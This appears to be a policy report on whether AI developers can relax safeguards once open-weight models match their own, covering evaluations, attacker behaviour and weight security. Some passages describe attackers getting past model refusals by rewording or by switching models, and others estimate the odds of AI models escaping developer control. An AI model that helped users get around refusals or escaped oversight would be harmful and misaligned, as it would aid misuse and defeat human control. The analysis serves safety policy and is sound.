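Anthropic also asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model to review the August chapter on misalignment, with access to internal documents and messages. The review described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair and published them with the report, but did not revise the chapter to address them fully. A model made by the company is hardly an independent reviewer, but the review gave readers information they would not otherwise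 have had.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of any risk report, but it did not request one in August. Without such a request, the policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The board and the Trust would have to approve a decision to go ahead because other companies' models are just as dangerous, but that decision would not necessarily need an external review.

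## Whether a developer can tell that an open model is equivalent

A developer that defends a decision by pointing to someone else's model needs to know that the other model is as dangerous as its own. Williams and colleagues divide the problem into three steps. The developer first determines whether the other model has crossed the same capability threshold, then whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and finally whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. A developer can investigate the first two by testing the models, but the third depends largely on what attackers do.

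### Mistakes in judging a rival

A developer may overestimate a rival's open model and relax its own safeguards even though attackers have nothing as capable. Developers find it hard to assess even their own models. Williams and colleagues recall that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a developer may have only the published documentation, which can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

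Z.ai placed the coding ability of its open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on unpublished software tasks, so it could not have seen the answers in training. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had relied on Z.ai's description, it could have wrongly concluded that an open model matched Opus 4.7.

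Two models can also cross the same threshold and still differ a great deal in capability. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers everything from a model that can just meaningfully help a novice to one just short of "Critical". In the earlier invented example, the open model gave attackers half the chance of success that the developer's model did, so the number of attacks doubled once the developer removed its safeguards.

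When comparing safeguards, a developer can make the corresponding mistake of underestimating its rival's. Companies keep some protections confidential, and outsiders can't discover all of them by watching a model's behaviour. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards, and may be biased towards overrating their own and underrating their competitors'. Both mistakes push a developer towards relaxing its protections, which is also the cheaper choice.

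### Why open weights are easier to check

A developer can download an open-weight model and test it as often as it likes, without the rival's permission. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check it had set the model up correctly. It avoided Z.ai's own service because the results there might have been different, especially for safeguards.

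Closed rival models are harder to test. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, which also tried to test Claude Opus 4.7 but couldn't finish the hacking benchmark because Opus refused so consistently. A rival developer would have the same trouble unless Anthropic agreed to provide a version without safeguards.

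A developer hardly needs to measure an open model's safeguards, because users can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already modified thousands of text models to do so. The developer's own safeguards are therefore almost certainly stronger, and they will stay stronger. The comparison with a closed rival can change from week to week. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web, but xAI and Google can still patch those models.

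Filtering the training data is a partial exception, but an ability missing as a result is better counted as a difference in capability. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how well filtering works against hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as defending against it.

Open weights make the capability comparison harder in one way, because attackers can train an open model further. The developer therefore needs to know how dangerous the model could become, as well as how dangerous it is when downloaded.

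### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to answer that question about its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but could not build one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

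OpenAI compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold in both domains.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | gpt-oss after extra training, compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
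| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on know-how that may require contacts in the field | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out why an experiment failed, using 52 unpublished protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |
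| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio (average) | Answer questions on pathogens, molecular biology and virology | Similar | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, the only one tested |

The downloaded version of gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer. After extra training, it scored above the human experts' 20% or so. A developer that tested only the downloaded version would have badly underestimated the model. However, gpt-oss still fell short of the expert standard of 54% at finding mistakes in protocols.

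The extra training made little difference to gpt-oss's hacking ability. OpenAI tested this with puzzles from security competitions and five simulated computer networks, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. It did not run the hacking tests on the other open-weight models, so the study can't show whether gpt-oss was better than them at hacking.

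OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights.

OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training as gpt-oss, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was and overstated the marginal risk of releasing it. Because this bias went against releasing the model, OpenAI's conclusion in favor of release is more convincing.

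The same uneven test would also be cautious for a closed developer considering relaxing its safeguards, because it would make the open model look weaker and the developer less likely to find parity. It would be dangerous to do the opposite, giving the open model extra training but testing the developer's own model with refusals switched on, because the two could then appear equal when they were not. For estimating total risk, testing an open model without extra training gives a figure that is too low.

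The study also suggests that open models were still short of parity at the time. The best of them seemed to be no more capable than the specially trained gpt-oss. That model was mostly below o3, and o3 was itself below High. OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. On this evidence, it could not have used its adjustment clause to relax ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards.

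### Parity in one domain but not in another

By the summer of 2026, open models were much closer. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. CAISI, however, found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten tasks that involved developing an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese ones. The difference probably lies in how openly the requests stated a harmful purpose.

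CAISI's capability scores show that a general comparison can be misleading. CAISI switched off the American models' external safeguards for these tests so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics competition | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
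| Translating software into another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Developing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models scored about the same in mathematics and science. GLM-5.2 even did slightly better than Mythos Preview in mathematics, but its score for developing exploits was less than 40% of Mythos Preview's. This gap did not appear in the mathematics scores partly because the test had become too easy to separate the models. SemiAnalysis similarly calls every benchmark the product of a particular era and warns against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods.

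Similarly, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, but lagged far behind frontier models in hacking. In a joint evaluation by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

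The difference was larger when models had to exploit flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Models also got credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

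Even within hacking, an open model can match a closed model on one kind of task and trail it on another. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on long attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* likewise found the model strongest on limited technical tasks. A developer that worries about help with single steps and one that worries about fully automated attacks could therefore reach different conclusions about the same open model.

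Much less public evidence exists for biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence about other abilities. A developer that wants to adjust a biological rating would therefore need to do most of the testing itself.

### How Kimi K3.1 Pro changed the comparison

A developer that checked Kimi K3 in the summer would have needed to repeat the check in the autumn, because Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights on November 4. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

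The score was lower because Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. The model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% failed by a version trained with that material. On a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, almost the same as Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but Moonshot said it was still behind the best closed models at hacking.

Removing abilities from K3.1 Pro may achieve little if attackers can use another model instead. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than K3.1 Pro. A closed developer should therefore compare its model with the open model most capable of the harm in question, which may not be the most capable overall. It should also check whether further training could restore the abilities that K3.1 Pro lost.

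### What a lag of a few months means

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. They usually find the earliest closed model that was about as good as a given open model, then measure the time between the two releases.

| Source | What it measures | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
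| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on hacking overall | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on general ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking overall | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models on general ability (average) | About 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on general ability, at the release of its weights | 64 days |

Epoch AI's hacking estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and its general estimate comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). CAISI found that open models were closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI found the opposite. They used different tests and mostly different models, so a two-month difference between domains may not mean much. The lag in hacking seems to have shrunk since 2025, when AISI put it at 6 to 10 months.

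A developer can also make its own model sound closer to the frontier than it is. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The warning was reasonable, since a model can be dangerous without being the best, but Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was at least six months behind the frontier.

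Even with a short lag, the open model matches an earlier closed model, which may not be the one the developer is rating. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi 368 to 337. Anthropic could cite Kimi as evidence that Fable 5.1 had an open equal in general ability, but not that Fable 5.2 did. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which also have ratings.

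A lag of a few months can leave a considerable gap in capability. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can thus handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Progress can also come in jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its estimates do not predict whether open models will repeat them.

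Parity with a particular closed model should last, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release. Once an open model matches Fable 5.1 at some dangerous task, Anthropic needs to check again only if it improves Fable 5.1 or gives it better tools. But a finding that no open model has caught up can go out of date with the next open-model release.

### What evidence would be enough

A developer that wants to rely on parity should first use its threat model to list the steps at which attackers most need help. It should then compare the exact model it is rating with the best open models at each of those steps. If an open model explained a protocol equally well but was much worse at working out why an experiment failed, it would not be equivalent, because failed experiments may be what stops a novice.

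Both models should be tested with the same tools and with refusals disabled. Ideally, both should also get extra training on the dangerous task. If the developer can train only one of them, it should train its own model, so that any bias favors keeping the safeguards. Some of the tests should be unpublished, and none should be so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks.

The developer also needs enough questions to detect a difference. Suppose two models each answer half of a 52-question test correctly. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points. A tie on such a test is weak evidence that the models are equal. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 770 questions. Drug researchers deal with a similar problem by deciding in advance how much worse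 a new treatment may be, then requiring the whole interval to stay within that limit. A developer could do the same with an open model.

A developer should compare what attackers could achieve with the same budget as well as with the same number of attempts. AISI gave each model the same amount of text to work with, but one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times. Extra attempts don't always help, though. When OpenAI had gpt-oss answer biology questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, the scores did not improve.

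Even excellent test scores do not show how much a model helps people. For biology, the developer should run an uplift trial with three groups of novices: one with the open model, one with its own model without safeguards, and one with neither. If the two groups with models did about equally well, that would be much stronger evidence of equivalence than similar benchmark scores. The developer would need to stop the trial well short of anything dangerous, so some uncertainty would remain.

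Someone other than the developer should check the result, because the developer could save a lot by finding parity. CAISI has already tested closed American models, with their external safeguards switched off, alongside open ones, so outside testing of this kind is possible. Testing every rival thoroughly would be expensive, and OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to give all its comparison models the extra training. But a developer needs only one open model that is good enough, so it could use cheaper tests to choose the best one or two in each domain and run the full comparison only on those.

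## Whether attackers switch to the open model

Even if an open model passes every test of equivalence, it makes a developer's safeguards redundant only if attackers use it. Williams and colleagues address this in the third step of their test, where they ask whether total risk would stay about the same if the developer weakened the safeguards on its own model. To answer, the developer has to decide how large an increase in risk would matter, then work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding that limit. Neither OpenAI's marginal-risk clause nor Anthropic's former one includes a number for that limit.

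### Three conditions for misuse

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues judge whether each of the three conditions mentioned earlier is likely to hold:

- Attackers know that the open model can help them (questionable).
- They can switch to it with little trouble (questionable).
- They gain nothing from using both models (unlikely).

An attacker may not realise that a model can help him, because information about its dangerous abilities may not be public. If a well-known developer weakened the safeguards on its model, he might learn from using it that AI could help with his plan. Attackers' ignorance probably protects the public less in hacking than in biology, because government institutes publish how well open models attack simulated networks, while much less is public about biology.

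Williams and colleagues think an attacker can usually switch models easily, but that moving from a closed model to an open one is harder because he may have to set up and run the open model himself. He could pay a hosting company to run it, but the company might notice what he was doing.

If attackers can do more harm with the frontier and open models together than with either alone, the developer's safeguards would still prevent some harm even if every attacker had the open model.

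Williams and colleagues don't present their list as complete. One could add that safeguards not only withhold help but also catch people through monitoring, which an attacker escapes by switching to downloaded weights. In each case in its September threat report, Anthropic disrupted the activity and, where appropriate, shared what it had learned with authorities and other companies.

### Which models attackers use

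Most of the public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows attackers using closed models, although capable open ones were free to download. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models take considerable technical skill and computing power. Check Point's *The agentic era arrives* reports that even experienced sellers of hacking tools call running their own model "more of a burden than something productive".

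The security company CrowdStrike found 6.5 times as many mentions of ChatGPT on criminal forums as of any other model, according to Transmit Security. This shows that attackers know about closed models, but it is weaker evidence that they use them, since a mention may be a complaint.

Some services that look like alternatives to closed models run on them. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service whose sellers advertised it as an independent model, relied on commercial models. ThreatDown, a security company, also traced some of the most active criminal AI tools to mainstream providers.

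Criminals even steal access to closed models. Anthropic reports that several groups now pursue nothing else, and often resell the access. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen access. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

These thefts suggest that criminals think closed models are worth some effort to get, though not necessarily because the models are more capable. With stolen access, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears to be the victim's own. Someone who runs an open model has to find their own hardware.

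State-linked groups also use closed models even when open-weight models are easier to get. Anthropic found Chinese security offices using Claude, although it does not offer Claude in China and Chinese companies publish some of the best open-weight models. One local state security bureau used Claude to write a manual on AI for surveillance work.

But much of this evidence is older than the strongest open models. Anthropic's cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and GLM-5.2 came out only in June. Lawfare describes a hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers know this from files on a machine he used for the attacks. He may have picked the most capable models he could get, so his choice is weak evidence of what he would do if an open model were just as good.

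There are also signs that attackers are moving to open models. In SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026), the threat intelligence company Flashpoint reports that criminals are running custom models without safeguards, and that much of their tooling has disappeared from public view. In July 2026, ThreatDown counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that their publishers described as free of guardrails. Many people may want such models for harmless reasons, and nobody knows how many criminals use them. According to Lawfare, open models are already speeding up expert hackers' work.

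Other attackers use more than one model. KERO's *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reports that OpenAI found many malicious groups using ChatGPT alongside other companies' models, including Claude. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The finished platform ran on locally installed models, so banning him ended his work with Claude but did not affect the platform. Using two models doesn't prove that an attacker needed both, but cases like these support Williams and colleagues' doubts about the last condition.

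### What attackers do when a model refuses

The models attackers use now are an imperfect guide to whether they would switch to an open one, because an attacker has no reason to leave a closed model that helps him. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques. They may have stayed with closed models only because the safeguards had not stopped them.

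A developer deciding whether to keep its safeguards needs to know what attackers do when they can't get past a refusal. The few documented cases differ. In Biasini's logs, one attacker switched from a model that refused him to an uncensored one, which completed the task. His switch is consistent with the argument for weaker safeguards.

Other attackers stay with the model that refused them and try again. When Claude refused some requests from the operator of a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, he negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform.

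In one of Anthropic's biology cases, Claude's classifiers blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude refused, and later sent biology requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether any of those models had open weights.

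In the other case, a researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and far less useful than a stronger model's would have been. It does not accuse the scientists in either case of intending harm.

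The bird flu researcher could have downloaded an open model instead, and perhaps did. Anthropic would have had no way of knowing. If the researcher didn't, the safeguards made a difference even though an alternative was available.

An attacker's easiest alternative may be another model from the same company. Apart from one attempt at distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This could also be because Anthropic missed some misuse, or because those models were newer or harder to get. But if attackers are moving to Anthropic's older models, the company can still improve the safeguards on them, which it can't do for a rival's open weights.

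### What the reports cannot show

A developer's count of the people it catches misusing its service leaves out attackers who never use it. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that this sample is limited because more sophisticated attackers may deliberately choose open models, or other providers, to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

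Anthropic's data would look the same whether half of attackers had switched to open models or 95% had. If each of the 832 accounts belonged to one attacker, the first case would mean another 832 attackers were using open models, and the second would mean about 15,800 were. The number of accounts is also not a reliable count of attackers, since one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them.

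Every available source misses some attackers, but some include evidence from outside a single company's service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, draws on investigations of break-ins as well as misuse of Google's Gemini models.

| Source | Where its evidence comes from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accounts that use Claude | Attackers who use only other models |
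| Biasini | Logs left on attackers' machines by tools that use cloud models | Models that run locally |
| SiliconANGLE, on Flashpoint's research | Mostly criminal forums, encrypted channels and attackers' infrastructure | Private tools that attackers neither discuss nor expose |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini, investigations of break-ins and its own research | Attacks that nobody detects or asks Google to investigate |

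According to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, criminals now produce malicious code and phishing messages "mostly" in private environments, which leaves defenders with a major gap in visibility. That gap also makes "mostly" hard to check, because outsiders can't reliably compare the amount of activity they can't observe with the amount of misuse on commercial services. Flashpoint also includes tools for getting around commercial models' safeguards in this trend, so not all of the hidden activity involves open weights.

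Nearly all this evidence concerns hacking, fraud, propaganda and surveillance. Very few groups may be trying to make biological weapons, so any estimate of the percentage that would switch to the open model would be a guess about a handful of people. A developer can't safely assume that these groups would choose models the way ordinary cybercriminals do.

Researchers could measure part of this directly by giving people with a realistic level of skill a harmless stand-in task, having a closed model refuse to help, and recording how many find an open model, get it running and finish the task. Police who seize criminals' computers could also record which models they find. Neither method would give the exact share of attackers who switch, since volunteers lack a criminal's motivation and police see only the criminals they catch, but either would be better than counting banned accounts.

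### How much depends on the share

In the invented example of 50 attackers, the developer's safeguards prevent 0.405 × (1 − s) attacks a year, where s is the share of attackers who use the open model. The value of the safeguards therefore falls in direct proportion to s. Without the safeguards, every attacker would get help from one model or the other, and the expected number of attacks would be 0.5 a year for any value of s.

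| Share using the open model | Attacks per year with safeguards | Attacks per year that the safeguards prevent | Increase in total risk if the developer removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.095 | 0.405 | 426% |
| 40% | 0.257 | 0.243 | 95% |
| 60% | 0.338 | 0.162 | 48% |
| 80% | 0.419 | 0.081 | 19% |
| 95% | 0.480 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0% |

If 60% of attackers use the open model, the safeguards still prevent about one attack every six years, compared with about one every 49 years if 95% use it. A developer willing to accept a 5% increase in total risk could remove its safeguards only if about 94% of attackers were already using the open model. Nobody has measured this share well enough to tell 40% from 80%, let alone 80% from 95%. These figures are also based on a fixed number of attackers, 50, although an open release could attract more.

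The share also has to reflect how dangerous the attackers are. Suppose ten skilled attackers account for 80% of the expected attacks, both with AI and without it. If those ten switched to the open model and the other 40 did not, the developer's safeguards would prevent only 0.081 attacks a year, the same as in the 80% row of the table, although only 20% of the attackers had switched. If the 40 less skilled attackers switched and the ten did not, the safeguards would prevent 0.324 attacks a year.

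Skilled attackers may well switch first, because they can run an open model more easily and have more reason to avoid monitoring. Counting the attackers who stay on the closed model would then overstate how much harm its safeguards still prevent. But some skilled attackers do use closed models. The Russian espionage group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware, for example, was using Claude.

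### Harm without an attacker

Substitution hardly applies to accidents such as bad medical advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service built on an open model has 10 million users and no protections, and seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A closed developer has 200 million users, and its protections cut that rate by 90%. The open service then harms 100 people a year and the closed one 200. If the closed developer dropped its protections because its rival had none, it would harm 2,000 people a year, and the total would rise from 300 to 2,100. The closed developer's protections prevent those 1,800 cases whether or not the open service has protections of its own.

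The exception is a user who finds a chatbot too cautious, for example about medical questions, and moves to a less careful one, where the first developer's caution no longer protects them. That could be a reason to make a safeguard less annoying, but it affects only the people who move. Williams and colleagues think structural risks, which come from the way AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow as companies deploy more risky models.

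The risk of losing control of a model depends on the developer's own systems, including what its models can access and how closely it monitors them, so what other companies have released matters even less here. Biasini notes that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an approved test with relaxed safeguards.

If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With ten such models, the probability would be about 9.6%.

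The chance of at least one escape nearly doubles only because each model's probability is small. The calculation also assumes the models fail independently, which may be wrong if their developers use similar methods or if one distilled its model from the other's. If the models always failed together, the probability of at least one escape would remain 1%. But any escape would then involve both models, and Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

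Safeguards against loss of control keep most of their value after a rival releases its model. Suppose monitoring reduces the chance that the developer's model escapes from 1% to 0.1%, while the chance for the rival's model stays at 1%. The probability of at least one escape is about 1.1% with monitoring and 1.99% without it. Monitoring therefore reduces the overall risk by 0.89 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the rival's model did not exist.

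## What each rating requires of safeguards

All twelve company policies that METR compared include measures against misuse of a deployed model, and eleven also include security for the weights. An open-weight release makes some of these protections much less useful and others only slightly less. It hardly affects the usefulness of monitoring a developer's own models for misaligned behaviour. A company that raised or lowered every safeguard according to a single rating would therefore set some of them at the wrong level.

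The table sets out what each rating could reasonably require once an open model is equally capable.

| Safeguard | If the rating falls | If the rating holds | If the rating rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | Narrow them, after estimating how many more attacks this would allow | Keep them and reduce false refusals | Strengthen them, especially against attackers who split work between models |
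| Vetting of trusted users | Admit more specialists, with lighter checks | Keep the same checks | Admit defenders sooner, with strict identity checks |
| Account monitoring | Keep it | Keep it | Look harder for distillation and for work begun on another model |
| Security for the weights | Relax it for a matched model, but keep controls on insiders and on the model itself | Keep the level that the model's capabilities call for | Protect unreleased models and research methods better |
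| Monitoring of the developer's own models | No change | No change | Strengthen it if a rival's incident reveals a shared weakness |

### Security for the weights

Stealing a model is much harder than downloading one. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes one kind of thief that companies should guard against, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Such a group would have little reason to spend the money if it could download an equally capable model for free.

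The code exempts a model from its entire commitment on security if the model's capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. If the two models are equally capable, a company that has signed the code must still protect its model's weights.

The code does not specify whether a company's model must be inferior to the open model in every domain or only overall. This matters because open models are stronger in some domains than in others. GLM-5.2 narrowly beat Claude Mythos Preview in a mathematics competition but was far worse at developing exploits, and the mathematics result would be an absurd reason to leave Mythos Preview without safeguards. Under the code, companies should interpret its commitments in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That supports requiring the open model to be ahead in every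 dangerous domain.

Such a finding is harder to make than one about a single domain. Suppose a company compares the models in five domains and has a 90% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, it has a 59% chance of being right about all five. A thief gets all of the model's abilities, so a mistake about one domain could make the theft worthwhile.

The exemption also removes security requirements that address dangers other than theft. The security commitment includes sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and checks for tampering with the training data. A better open model elsewhere reduces neither danger. Other parts of the code partly fill this gap. Companies must still judge the risk of losing control of a model acceptable before they proceed, and must report a model's escape within five days of learning that the model was involved.

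Google DeepMind's provision is looser. The company may adjust its recommended security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

| | EU code of practice | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models that count | Only models that anyone can download | Any publicly available model with weaker security, apparently including closed ones |
| How the developer's model must compare | Inferior | Not meaningfully different |
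| Effect | Exempt from the whole security commitment | The company may adjust its recommended security level |

Google DeepMind's reasons for its biological security level lend some support to this provision. The company thinks the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable of more sophisticated kinds of theft. But they can easily download an open model, so the release of one matters far more to them than a closed developer's security does.

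Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build something more powerful. The same provision for adjustment applies to these models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the policy still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The company could therefore make the comparison itself and act on it without outside confirmation.

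Even if the open model matches the stolen one in every dangerous domain, a thief may still learn something from the stolen weights. They reveal much of the model's design, and whoever has them can run the model as often as they like. Companies that distil Claude now need thousands of fraudulent accounts and see only a shortened version of its reasoning, which Anthropic provides. A thief with the weights would need no accounts and could read all of the reasoning.

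The greater danger is the theft of a newer model. A developer's unreleased models may be months ahead of any model that people can download, and they often share servers, staff and passwords with the older ones. Relaxing security for a matched model would be safest if the developer first moved that model to separate systems. The move would also cost money, so relaxing security may save less than expected.

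### Refusals and classifiers

Classifiers differ from weight security because many of the people they stop have not switched to the open model. In the invented example of 50 attackers, 20 still use the developer's model after the open release, and its safeguards stop 18 of them. A thief able to steal weights can almost certainly download and run a free model, but an ordinary attacker may not know which one to choose, or may not want the trouble of running it.

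The EU code also treats the two protections differently. It does not exempt a model from safety measures, such as refusals and classifiers, when an open-weight model surpasses it. Companies may study competitors' models when they assess risk, which leaves some room for an argument based on marginal risk, but they must conclude that the risks from their own model are acceptable.

The code also lets a company skip some work, including outside evaluations, if its model is about as safe as a "safe reference model" or safer. The company must know enough about the reference model to assess it and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. An open model that could help someone make a pathogen would be unlikely to qualify, even though a rival's dangerous model can excuse a company from security requirements.

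Weakening classifiers also carries legal and commercial risks. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that once recognised a danger and guarded against it would struggle to argue later that the harm was unforeseeable. They add that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and that lowering safeguards could damage public trust in the whole industry.

### The cost of blocking legitimate users

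Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported in July that security researchers were leaving American models for open ones, some of them Chinese. Safeguards meant to stop hackers were hindering researchers who study attacks, as well as some defenders. The open models were more flexible and ran on the researchers' own machines.

Restrictions can also affect people they were not aimed at. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes limits that Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5 to keep out Chinese AI developers. The strongest objections came from Western researchers, and Anthropic soon made concessions.

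Complaints and departures show that the problem is real but not how common it is. A developer could ask specialists to review a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were legitimate. It could then check whether the customers it had wrongly blocked used the service less over the next few months than similar customers who got answers. It would need both figures, because a false refusal that delays someone by thirty seconds is much less serious than one that makes a hospital's security team change models.

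The open release makes these costs harder to justify even if they stay the same, because the safeguards prevent fewer attacks. In the invented example, the cost per attack prevented is 2.5 times as high once 60% of attackers use the open model, and 20 times as high once 95% do.

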